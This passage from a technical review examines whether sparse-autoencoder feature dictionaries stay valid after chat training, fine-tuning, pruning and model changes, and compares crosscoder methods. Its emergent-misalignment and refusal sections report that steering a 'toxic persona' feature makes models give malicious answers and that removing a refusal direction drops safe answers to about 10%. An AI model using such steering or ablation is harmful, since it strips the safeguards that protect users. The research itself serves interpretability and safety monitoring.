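On Qwen, the base dictionary explained 17 points less variance than the chat dictionary but raised the loss by less. The choice of text may explain this. On the Pile, Qwen's chat version has a loss of 2.99 and its base version 2.29, so a base dictionary could improve the predictions by pulling activations back towards those of the base model. The results on the chat model's own answers to instructions fit this explanation, with the base dictionary raising the loss by 0.69 and the chat dictionary by 0.58. A team should therefore run the splice test on the kind of text that the updated model will handle.

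The transfer failed completely on Gemma. The explained variance was −1,499%, which means that the squared error was 16 times the variance and that always predicting the mean would have worked far better. The researchers attribute this to the weights, which differ much more between the base and chat versions of Gemma v1 than in other pairs of base and chat models.

A later experiment suggests that comparing the activations of a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same text is an easy way to tell in advance that the base model's dictionary may fail. For a Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned on Python code, the average cosine similarity between the two sets of activations was only 0.66, and the base dictionary failed. For a Mistral-7B fine-tuned on maths problems, the similarities were close to 1, and the dictionary still worked.

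### Extreme activations and a short repair

The table excludes activations at about 0.2% of tokens for Mistral's chat version, nearly all of them at the start-of-text token or line breaks. These activations look like the outliers that Delisle and Tan describe, and neither dictionary could reconstruct the other model's outliers.

When the researchers included these tokens, the base dictionary's explained variance fell from 60.9% to 32.2% on Mistral and from 59.2% to −160% on Qwen. The increase in loss also grew, from 0.10 to 0.14 on Mistral and from 0.24 to 0.70 on Qwen.

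A short further training run recovered most of the lost explained variance. The researchers continued training the Mistral base dictionary on chat-model activations for 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for a dictionary trained from scratch. With the outliers included, explained variance rose from 32.2% to 65.4%, against 69.4% for the chat dictionary, and the further-trained dictionary used fewer active features (86 against 101). On Qwen, 2.5 million tokens brought explained variance to 74.2%, against 76.2% for the chat dictionary. They did not try this with the Gemma dictionary.

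They also did not check whether the repaired features were as easy to interpret as before. Further training moves the decoder vectors, so a feature's old label may no longer fit. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained their pooled GPT-2 features for only about 2 million tokens, some of them drifted to less stable directions. Anyone who repairs a dictionary this way should keep the old decoder, find the features that moved most, and score their labels again.

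### Six newer model pairs

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated the test on newer models. They trained TopK dictionaries with 65,536 features at three depths in the base versions of two Gemma 2, two Llama 3 and two Qwen2.5 models. They then changed the text and the model one at a time to separate these two causes of a worse fit.

Switching from web text to chat logs raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. It is unclear from the paper whether these are percentage points. Dictionaries trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, despite using only a quarter as many training tokens.

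Most of the loss therefore came from the text. A team could probably recover some of it by adding chat logs to the base dictionary's training data, without using the chat model. The Qwen2.5 models lost almost nothing in any comparison, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the base models' pre-training data.

The 2024 researchers had concluded from their results that base and chat models have very similar activations. Galichin and colleagues argue that similarity explains only part of the transfer. They ran the same web text through both versions of each model and found that, depending on the layer, between 13% and 17% of tokens had activations with a cosine below 0.9. For these tokens they computed

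$$\text{ER} = \frac{\|x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_{\text{chat}}\|^2}{\|x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}}\|^2}$$

averaging the top and the bottom over tokens. Here $\hat{x}_{\text{chat}}$ is the base dictionary's reconstruction of the chat model's activation. A ratio below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base model's activation is. The ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the old dictionary could represent a good part of what chat training had changed.

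They also measured how much the two models' active features overlap on the same token, by dividing the number of features active in both models by the number active in either. This ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. Since the dictionary keeps 100 features per token, the models shared between about 18 and 67 of them.

Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. In their view, chat training mostly changes when and how strongly existing features fire, and adds few new ones. The overlap figures probably overstate the drift, because a small change in an activation can swap features near the TopK cut-off. Galichin and colleagues calculated overlap only for tokens whose activations had diverged, so there is no figure for how much swapping occurs when activations barely change.

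### When the reconstruction is good and the label is wrong

A dictionary can reconstruct a new model's activations well even when its feature labels are no longer accurate, because explained variance depends only on the activations and their reconstructions, not on the text that produced them.

Suppose a base model has a feature that fires on descriptions of crimes and is labeled accordingly. Chat training then leads the model to use the same direction whenever it is about to refuse a request, including a harmless question about the maximum dose of a painkiller. The activation still contains the same decoder vector, so the dictionary reconstructs it as well as before, and neither explained variance nor the splice test would reveal the change. But a monitoring tool that relied on the label would flag the medical question as a description of a crime.

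Galichin and colleagues found a case of features changing roles while studying refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier work had shown that one direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses. They computed this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They then listed the 64 base-dictionary features that fired more strongly on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. Only 5 features appeared in both lists.

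Features chosen from the chat model affected refusal much more than those chosen from the base model. Galichin and colleagues combined the decoder vectors in each list of features to approximate the refusal direction, then removed each approximation from the chat model's activations while it answered 100 harmful requests. Removing the chat version cut the share of safe answers from about 100% to about 10%, as did removing the true direction. When they removed the base version, about 70% of answers were still safe. Adding the chat version made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests, while adding the base version had almost no effect.

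The base dictionary therefore contained directions that could control refusal, even though it was trained without a chat model. But a team that used the base model to choose features for detecting harmful requests would have picked 59 that were outside the chat model's top 64. Prompt formatting may explain some of the difference, because Galichin and colleagues read the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template and the base model's at a line break after the instruction.

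A team can look for changes of this kind by running the same text through both models and correlating each feature's activations. The later experiment on Gemma v1 and Mistral did this for about 1,000 features per model. The average correlation was 0.96 for the Mistral model fine-tuned on maths and 0.39 for the Gemma model fine-tuned on Python. Even on Gemma, about a tenth of the features had a correlation above 0.8, so some labels might still apply when the dictionary as a whole no longer works. However, the experiment used the same kind of web text that the dictionaries were trained on, and a feature that behaves as before on web pages could behave differently in a conversation.

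Features with a low correlation need a new label or at least a new detection score on the updated model.

### Fine-tuning on a single task

If fine-tuning for one task changed only a few features, a team could recheck those instead of the whole library. Two studies offer evidence on whether it does.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, with 2,000 examples each for logical inference, maths and refusing harmful requests, and 50 for calling software tools. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope 2, Google's collection for the Gemma 3 models. They had been trained on the instruction-tuned version of the model, which was also the starting point for the fine-tuning. Chopra compared activations and sparse codes before and after fine-tuning on held-out examples. With dictionaries of 262,144 features, the average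 cosines at the end of training were:

| Task | Codes, layer 7 | Codes, layer 13 | Codes, layer 22 | Activations, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 | 0.960 |
| Maths | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 | 0.968 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 | 0.980 |
| Calling tools | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 | 0.976 |

Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide a large change in meaning. Part of the gap may arise because a large constant component in the activations keeps their cosine high. Suppose every activation is the sum of a constant vector of length 10 and a token-specific vector of length 2 at right angles to it. If fine-tuning turned the token-specific part by 90 degrees, the cosine between the old and new activations would still be 0.96. An SAE subtracts a learned constant before encoding, so its code would change almost completely. A cosine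 of 0.96 between raw activations is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary's features fire as they did before. It would be better to subtract the mean activation before making this comparison.

Chopra also found that a single direction accounted for between 68% and 89% of the variance in the activation changes at layer 7, depending on the task. At layer 22, the top direction accounted for between 17% and 33%. The changes are therefore spread over many directions in the later layers, where the codes changed most.

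The evidence on which features changed is much weaker. Chopra reports that fine-tuning disrupted features unrelated to the task, such as code features after training on logical inference, and that safety training mainly affected early layers. But for each unusual direction of change, Chopra listed only the ten features that switched on or off most often, so the 40% code features reported for logical inference are four features out of ten. The claim about safety training compares 30 listed features at layer 7 with 10 at layer 22, but that difference only reflects the number of unusual directions, which was three at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

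In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, a set of 817 maths examples, and applied the same dictionary at layer 25 before and after fine-tuning. The 100 features that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. That is a high concentration for a dictionary with many thousands of features, but the other 75% was spread over the remaining features.

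When Zhang and colleagues set the most changed features to zero, accuracy on maths problems dropped quickly, while zeroing random features did little harm. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes a small set of features tied to the skill it trains. The control is weak because features that change a lot on maths text are likely to be active on maths text anyway, and removing those would hurt accuracy even if fine-tuning had not changed them. A better control would remove features that are equally active on maths problems but barely changed.

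Their method can also help predict, before any fine-tuning, which labels will need rechecking. They put worked examples from the training set into the original model's prompt and recorded which features changed. Of the 100 features that changed most this way, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most after fine-tuning. A team could start its checks with that list, but on these figures it would miss 43 of the 100 features that fine-tuning changed most.

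Zhang and colleagues assumed, based on earlier work, that a feature usually represents a similar concept after fine-tuning. If a feature's activation changes a lot, the model may now use the same concept more, in which case the label is still right, or the feature may have taken on a new role. Neither study rescored labels on the fine-tuned models, so their figures show where a library needs checking but not how many labels became false.

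### Pruned models

Developers also prune models, setting a fraction of the weights to zero, to reduce the computing resources needed to run them. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical strength of the input it receives, then removes the lowest-scoring weights in each row of the weight matrix.

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) ran published Gemma Scope dictionaries on pruned copies of two models. They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss (lower is better).

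| Model | Pruning | Unexplained variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 30% | 0.016 | 822 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 50% | 0.024 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 50% | 0.077 | Over 1,000,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 410 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 30% | 0.283 | 489 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 50% | 0.373 | 904 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude, 50% | 0.533 | 303,290 |

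Borobia and colleagues conclude that teams can keep using existing dictionaries on models pruned with Wanda, at least at moderate levels. On Gemma 3 1B, unexplained variance rose only from 0.011 to 0.024 at 50% pruning. But the model was unusable at that level, with a perplexity of 34,020, which corresponds to a next-token loss of 10.4, up from 4.2. The good fit is therefore little evidence that the features still mean anything.

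The low figures for Gemma 3 may also reflect a few very large activation values. The published dictionary left only 1.1% of the variance unexplained with about 11 active features per token. Borobia and colleagues trained their own dictionaries on the same model after rescaling every activation dimension to the same variance. These dictionaries left 36.7% unexplained with 64 active features. A few dominant dimensions, like those Delisle and Tan found, would produce this difference.

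The most useful result is probably for Gemma 2 2B with 30% Wanda pruning, where perplexity rose by about a fifth but the dictionary's unexplained variance rose only from 0.267 to 0.283. Gemma's perplexity was already unusually high before pruning, which Borobia and colleagues attribute to the short stretches of text they used. Llama 3.2 1B held up best under pruning, with perplexity rising from 17.7 to 20.9 at 30%, but they did not test a published dictionary on it.

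They also trained new dictionaries on the pruned models and counted how many of the original model's features had a counterpart at the 0.7 threshold. After 30% Wanda pruning, 67% of features had one on Gemma 3 1B and 79% on Gemma 2 2B. Two dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds shared less than 4% of their features. Borobia and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the comparison measures real effects of pruning.

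A shared seed is a more likely explanation. The comparisons between models used seed 0 as the reference, which probably means that both dictionaries started from the same random weights. If so, some of the similarity would be left over from the start of training, as with the Gemma Scope dictionaries that Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov matched. The SAEs also trained on activations from only 1.5 million tokens, far fewer than in the other experiments on seeds.

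This would also explain their most surprising finding, that rare features survive pruning much better than frequent ones. On Gemma 3 1B with 30% Wanda pruning, 85% of the rarest fifth of features had a counterpart, compared with 35% of the most frequent fifth. A feature that seldom fires gets little training and stays close to its starting direction, which would be the same in both dictionaries. But Song and colleagues found that frequent features recur more often than rare ones when the seed changes, so the pruning result doesn't show that labels for rare concepts are safe.

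Borobia and colleagues also removed single features and found that the effect on the model's predictions was almost identical for features that survived pruning and features that did not (0.695 and 0.696 on Gemma 3 1B). But their procedure replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction before comparing the predictions with those of the unmodified model. Each figure therefore includes the SAE's reconstruction error, which could easily hide the effect of one feature.

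### One dictionary across versions of GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a TopK dictionary of 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using 136 billion tokens of pre-training text. They then ran it on the chat version of GPT-4o and on further fine-tuned copies of that version. They chose pre-training data because they expected the representations behind broad changes in behaviour to form during pre-training.

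The fine-tuned copies showed emergent misalignment, in which training on flawed examples of one narrow kind, such as insecure code or bad car advice, leads a model to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Wang and colleagues compared each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features that increased most, and ten had the strongest effects.

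The most effective feature was labeled "toxic persona". Adding its decoder vector made the original chat model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The change in its activation separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in the main comparison. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. So a dictionary trained on the base model was still useful for spotting signs of misalignment after chat training and further fine-tuning.

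The same feature shows why a label from the base model may need rewriting. In pre-training text, it responds most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or a villain in a story. OpenAI's research summary, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), reports that in the chat version the feature is most active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training) that ask the model to adopt an abnormal persona. A label based only on the pre-training examples would give a safety team little reason to connect the feature with jailbreaks. The two sets of examples probably come from different kinds of text, web pages and chat logs, and that difference may explain the change more than the model's training does.

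The dictionary could have missed several kinds of change. If chat training or fine-tuning created a new direction, a dictionary trained on the base model would have no feature for it, and the change would end up in the reconstruction error or spread over unrelated features. The dictionary also covered only one layer and was trained on documents but no chat logs. The results of Galichin and colleagues suggest that this difference in text alone worsens the fit.

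The ranking left out features that became less active. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 features at the bottom of the ranking and found several that moved misaligned models back towards normal behaviour when reactivated. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found changes in both directions in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features raised misalignment to as much as 62% in aligned models and lowered it close to the original rates in misaligned models.

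Any method that starts from differences in activation would also miss a feature that fires as often as before but has a different effect because later layers have changed. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes OpenAI's earlier approach as starting this way, by selecting the features whose activations differ most between the two models.

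The toxic persona feature also had fairly low activations in models fine-tuned on human-written data, including some that gave misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues think those answers came mostly from the models becoming incoherent, so the low activations may not be a failure of the feature.

They describe their case as fairly easy because they already knew which behaviour to look for and expected the brief fine-tuning to leave the model's representations largely unchanged. They suggest that longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders trained on both versions of the model.

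## Crosscoders on paired models: which features are new after a change

An old dictionary has no feature for a direction that later training adds. Suppose chat training gives a model a new direction for questions about its own feelings. This direction has a cosine of 0.5 with an old feature for second-person questions and is at right angles to every other feature. The old dictionary's best reconstruction activates the second-person feature at half strength, which captures a quarter of the new direction's squared length and leaves the rest as reconstruction error. Someone reading the feature labels would see only a weakly active feature for second-person questions.

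A second dictionary trained on the changed model would differ from the old one partly because of its seed, so a team couldn't tell which unmatched features were new to the model. A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning one dictionary for both models at once.

### One sparse code and two decoder vectors

Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained them on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They ran the same text through both models and recorded the activations of each after the same middle layer. A single encoder reads both activations and gives each feature one activation strength per token:

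$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\right)$$

Here $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$ are the two activations, and $e_j^{\text{base}}$ and $e_j^{\text{chat}}$ are the feature's two encoder rows. Each feature also has two decoder vectors, and the crosscoder rebuilds each model's activation from that model's own set:

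$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + c^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + c^{\text{chat}}$$

Since both sums use the same $f_j$, feature 512 is the same feature in both models. If only the chat model uses a feature, its base decoder vector has nothing useful to add, and training should shrink it towards zero. The lengths of the two vectors therefore indicate which model a feature belongs to. Minder and colleagues compare them with the relative norm difference:

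$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

A feature is classed as shared if $\Delta_j$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, chat-only if $\Delta_j$ is at least 0.9, and base-only if $\Delta_j$ is at most 0.1.

Suppose the feature for questions about the model's own feelings has a chat decoder vector of length 1.0 and a base decoder vector of length 0.1. Then $\Delta_j$ is ½ × (1 + 0.9) = 0.95, so the feature is chat-only. If the base vector had length 0.9, $\Delta_j$ would be 0.55 and the feature would be shared. At length 0.5, $\Delta_j$ would be 0.75, which fits neither group. A feature is shared if the shorter vector is at least 80% as long as the longer one, and chat-only if the base vector is at most 20% as long as the chat vector.

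### Why many "chat-only" features were in both models

Minder and colleagues first trained a crosscoder with an L1 penalty, as Lindsey and colleagues had done. It had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token, and was trained on a mix of web pages and chat logs. Using the 0.9 cut-off, 3,176 features counted as chat-only.

The penalty for each feature is its activation multiplied by the sum of its two decoder lengths:

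$$\mu \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

Here $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. Minder and colleagues show that this penalty can make a feature look chat-only even though the base model also has the concept.

In complete shrinkage, the concept is present in the base model but weaker. If a feature needs a chat vector of length 1.0 and a base vector of length 0.1, keeping the base vector raises the penalty from 1.0 to 1.1 per unit of activation. Dropping it adds only a small reconstruction error, because the concept is weak in the base model. If the saving is greater than the added error, training sets the base vector to zero. This would be less likely in an ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end, because its penalty would depend on the length of the joined vector, which the base part would raise only from 1.0 to about 1.005.

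In latent decoupling, a feature appears to be chat-only, but other features represent the same concept in the base model. If a shared feature has two decoder vectors of length 1 and an activation of 3, its penalty is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. The crosscoder could replace it with a chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with an activation of 3. The reconstruction would be identical, and the penalty would still be 3 + 3 = 6. The loss is therefore the same either way, even though a person reading the dictionary would much prefer the single shared feature.

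Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which the chat vector of a chat-only feature and the base vector of a base-only feature had a cosine above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features fired mainly on different text. Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that the two models sometimes encode a concept the same way but use it in different contexts. The drift of existing features that Galichin and colleagues describe would produce the same pattern, and anyone counting chat-only features would mistake a drifted feature for a new concept.

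### Testing whether a feature is really new

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues check how much of a supposedly chat-only feature is present in the base model's activations. They find the multiple of the feature's contribution that best fits the base activations over many tokens:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\|^2$$

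The method divides a feature's measured strength in the base activations by its measured strength in the chat activations. A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the feature, and one near 1 means both models have it equally.

For example, suppose a feature fires with strength 1 on 1,000 tokens. Its direction is present at that strength in the chat activations on all 1,000 tokens and in the base activations on 700. The best multiples are then 1.0 for chat and 0.7 for base, so the ratio is 0.7 and the feature isn't new.

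The same calculation can show what went wrong. If the feature's direction appears in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, shrinkage removed it from the dictionary. If it appears in the reconstruction, other features are already representing it.

Minder and colleagues counted a chat-only feature as false if its ratio was above 0.6. By this measure, 2,132 of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features (67%) were false.

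### What BatchTopK changed

They then trained a crosscoder of the same size and sparsity with BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations across a batch and has no penalty on decoder length. Without the penalty, removing a short but useful base vector no longer lowers the loss. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a shared feature in two, because the pair takes up two of the limited number of active slots.

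Only 134 features in this crosscoder were chat-only, and one of those was false. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on two Llama models, a medical fine-tune of Gemma's chat version, and a small Qwen-based reasoning model that had undergone further reinforcement learning. The table gives the number of features that appeared to exist only in the later model:

| Later model | L1: exclusive features | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive features | BatchTopK: false |
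|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

The BatchTopK counts are probably too low. In the Gemma chat comparison, 301 BatchTopK features had ratios below 0.2, which is strong evidence that the base model lacks them. At least 167 of these missed the 0.9 cut-off on decoder length. The L1 crosscoder had only 13 features with ratios that low. In the medical comparison, 13 BatchTopK features had ratios below 0.2, but none passed the length cut-off. A team should therefore rank features by the ratio as well as by decoder length.

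Many of the 134 features have a clear meaning. One fires much more strongly on "When were you scared?" (57.1) than on "When are people scared?" (15.7). Another fires when the user states something false. A third fires on a user's remark about disliking French people but not at all on a question about building a bomb, which a separate feature for harmful requests would cover.

About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Some of the apparently new ones may therefore reflect the chat format, which the base model probably saw rarely. An independent L1 crosscoder for the same two models, trained without Gemma's chat format, had only 265 chat-only features out of 16,384 (1.6%), compared with 4.3% in the larger L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing markers and the smaller dictionary could both explain the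 difference.

They also tested whether the features matter for behaviour. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta_j$, added the chat contributions of either the top or bottom half to the base model's activation, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far the next-token predictions were from the real chat model's. Over the first nine answer tokens they scored, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by $\Delta_j$ did not identify the features that mattered.

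Using all the features of either crosscoder closed 78% of the gap over those nine tokens and 59% over full answers. But over full answers, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder did not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the features did. So a list of chat-only features can miss a large part of what chat training changed.

### Llama and Qwen: reserving features for each model

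BatchTopK has its own bias, toward features that both models share. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model. Its total gain is 1.2, so training selects it over a feature that lowers the error by 1.0 in only one model. When they selected the strongest features separately for each model, they found more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and no more genuinely new features.

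Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reduce the bias by reserving part of the dictionary. Their dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC) divides the list of features into three parts: features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. The crosscoder rebuilds A's activations from A's part and the shared part, and B's activations from B's part and the shared part. Apart from a term that revives dead features, the loss is

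$$\mathcal{L} = \left\|x^A - \hat{x}^A_{A \cup S}\right\|^2 + \left\|x^B - \hat{x}^B_{B \cup S}\right\|^2$$

where $S$ stands for the shared part. A feature reserved for A has no decoder vector for B, so errors on B never influence it.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the DFC on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 existed in only one of the two simulated models. The DFC recovered more of these exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts while others matched no concept. They argue that for a safety audit, missing an important feature is worse than having to check a spurious one. The argument is weaker for a team maintaining a library, because each false exclusive feature would lead the team to wrongly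 retire an old label.

They then compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, which have different architectures and tokenizers. They used 131,072 features and 100 million pairs of activations from matching points in the text, and reserved 5% of the dictionary for exclusive features. The DFC and the standard crosscoder each explained 81.7% of the variance and had nearly the same label scores, so reserving features made little or no difference on these measures.

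In the standard crosscoder, even the most exclusive features kept some connection to both models. Among the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama, the Qwen decoder vector was typically about an eighth as long as the Llama vector. Among the 500 that leaned most towards Qwen, the Llama vector was about a fifth as long as the Qwen vector.

### Checking that a feature is exclusive

Real models have no list of true concepts to compare with, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised a test that doesn't rely on the crosscoder's decoder lengths. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a feature's decoder vector. They then steered the first model with the original vector and the second with the translated one. Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similarly the two models behaved, from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. A score of 5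 means the feature's effect did not transfer at all.

The DFC's exclusive features scored 5 more often than those of the standard crosscoder, many of which scored 1. The two crosscoders' shared features had almost the same distribution of scores. However, a feature can score 5 because the linear map is inaccurate for that direction. This may be more likely for rare concepts, which contribute little to the map's training. The comparison also covers only features that had a clear effect when used for steering.

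The DFC found a Qwen feature for agreement with positions of the Chinese Communist Party. When asked about Tiananmen Square, Qwen normally refused to answer. Strengthening the feature made Qwen produce propaganda-like text, and weakening it led to a more truthful answer. In Llama, the DFC found a feature for American exceptionalism.

A second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further, found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They had not known about this difference beforehand, though earlier work had led them to expect the political features.

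They report that most of the exclusive features do not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so they recommend the method as a first screen. Results also vary with the seed. The DFC found the Communist Party feature in all three seeds but the American exceptionalism feature in only two. Some narrower political features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, were also missing from some runs. A team that trained only one crosscoder could miss an important new feature for the same reason that a retrained SAE loses old ones.

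"Exclusive" here refers to the representation. Llama has no single direction that corresponds to the Qwen feature, but it may still encode information about the Party's positions. An old label might therefore still describe information in the new model, even if none of the new model's features match it.

The shared features can also help transfer a steering direction from one model to another. Jiralerspong and Bricken started with a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without a crosscoder, and picked the shared features whose Llama vectors were closest to it. They then averaged the Qwen vectors of those features, weighted by similarity. Steering Qwen with the result produced behaviour very similar to Llama's. The transfer worked even though no single feature in the dictionary matched the original direction well (the highest cosine was 0.38).

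Their method is less well tested on a base model and its fine-tuned version. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, they had trouble isolating features exclusive to one model, so the method may work better when a model is replaced than when it is updated.

### One dictionary for 32 training checkpoints

A crosscoder can cover more than two versions of a model. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used this to follow Pythia models through pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text.

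The dictionary reconstructs every row of the unembedding matrix at each of 32 training checkpoints. This matrix has one row per token and turns the model's last internal vector into a score for each possible next token. Each token has one code for all the checkpoints, and each feature has a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint. A feature counts as active for a token at a checkpoint only if its value in the token's code, multiplied by the length of its decoder vector at that checkpoint, exceeds a threshold. A feature can therefore appear or fade during training while keeping the same index in the dictionary. Because the dictionary describes weights, the results may not carry over to dictionaries of activations.

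For Pythia 160M, He and colleagues compared this design with ordinary SAEs:

| Dictionary | Features | Explained variance | Active features per row | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint only | 8,192 | 0.79 | 1,088 | 12.6 million |
| A separate SAE for each checkpoint | 8,192 each | 0.73 to 0.82 | 925 to 1,150 | 12.6 million each |
| One dictionary for 32 checkpoints | 8,192 | 0.78 | about 204 | 403 million |
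| One dictionary for 32 checkpoints | 24,576 | 0.92 | about 287 | 1.21 billion |

The first row shows the fit at the final checkpoint. The same SAE failed on early checkpoints, but this is a harder test than a product update because the early checkpoints are close to random weights.

The smaller dictionary spanning all the checkpoints has as many parameters as 32 separate SAEs combined, so using one shared set of feature numbers adds no parameters. The larger dictionary has about seven times as many parameters as Pythia 160M.

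He and colleagues also tested the smaller dictionary on eight checkpoints left out of training, by interpolating between the encoders and decoders for the nearest checkpoints used in training. Explained variance stayed within 0.011 of the score on the training checkpoints. A team with dictionaries for two releases might therefore be able to cover the versions between them with little extra compute. The test doesn't show whether the dictionary would fit a later version, because all eight checkpoints fell between ones used in training. It also covered only steps from 10,000 onwards, after the period of fastest change.

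### Why the counts of shared features are not survival rates

On Gemma 2 2B, 62,373 of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 73,728 features (85%) fell in the shared range. This does not show that 85% of a base-model library would survive chat training.

The crosscoder is a new dictionary, so the team's old labels don't apply directly to its features. To reuse them, the team would have to match the old decoder vectors to the crosscoder's decoder vectors for the base model. Some features would probably have no match because of the new seed, even if chat training had changed nothing.

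$\Delta_j$ compares only the lengths of a feature's two vectors, so a feature counted as shared can also point in different directions in the two models. Only 61% of the shared features (about 38,000, or 52% of the dictionary) had base and chat vectors with a cosine above 0.9. For the other shared features, an intervention built on the base model's direction may work less well on the chat model.

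The crosscoder also can't show whether a shared feature fires on the same text in both models, because it gives both models the same activation strength. Minder and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an old one that now fires in different places. To tell them apart, a team would still have to run the old dictionary on both models.

The number of exclusive features depends heavily on the training method. For the same two models, it was 3,176 with L1 and 134 with BatchTopK, and in a DFC the researcher largely sets it in advance. In the Pythia dictionaries, results also varied with the sparsity penalty and the choice of checkpoints. With 8,192 features, the share that stayed strong throughout pre-training was below 1% at the weakest penalty and 83% at the strongest, though the runs with stronger penalties also used an extra loss term for dead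 features. On Pythia 1B, 24% of features were strong early and then faded, but only 0.02% did so when the dictionary started at step 256.

For a team with an existing library, the most practical use of a crosscoder is to find features that need new labels. On Gemma 2 2B, the list would have between 134 and about 300 features, few enough to check by hand. An empty list is weak evidence that nothing changed, because the medical and reasoning models had no exclusive features under BatchTopK despite substantial further training.

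## Moving a dictionary to a separately trained model through a linear map

A dictionary's decoder vectors have no meaning in the activation space of another model trained from scratch, but the dictionary may still be usable if both models represent the same features in different coordinates. A team could then fit one linear map between the two spaces and use it to transfer every feature. A forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, makes a strong version of this claim, arguing that transformers with the same architecture but different random initializations have features that match only up to an unknown rotation. Anyone who reuses a steering vector in another model would then have to rotate it first.

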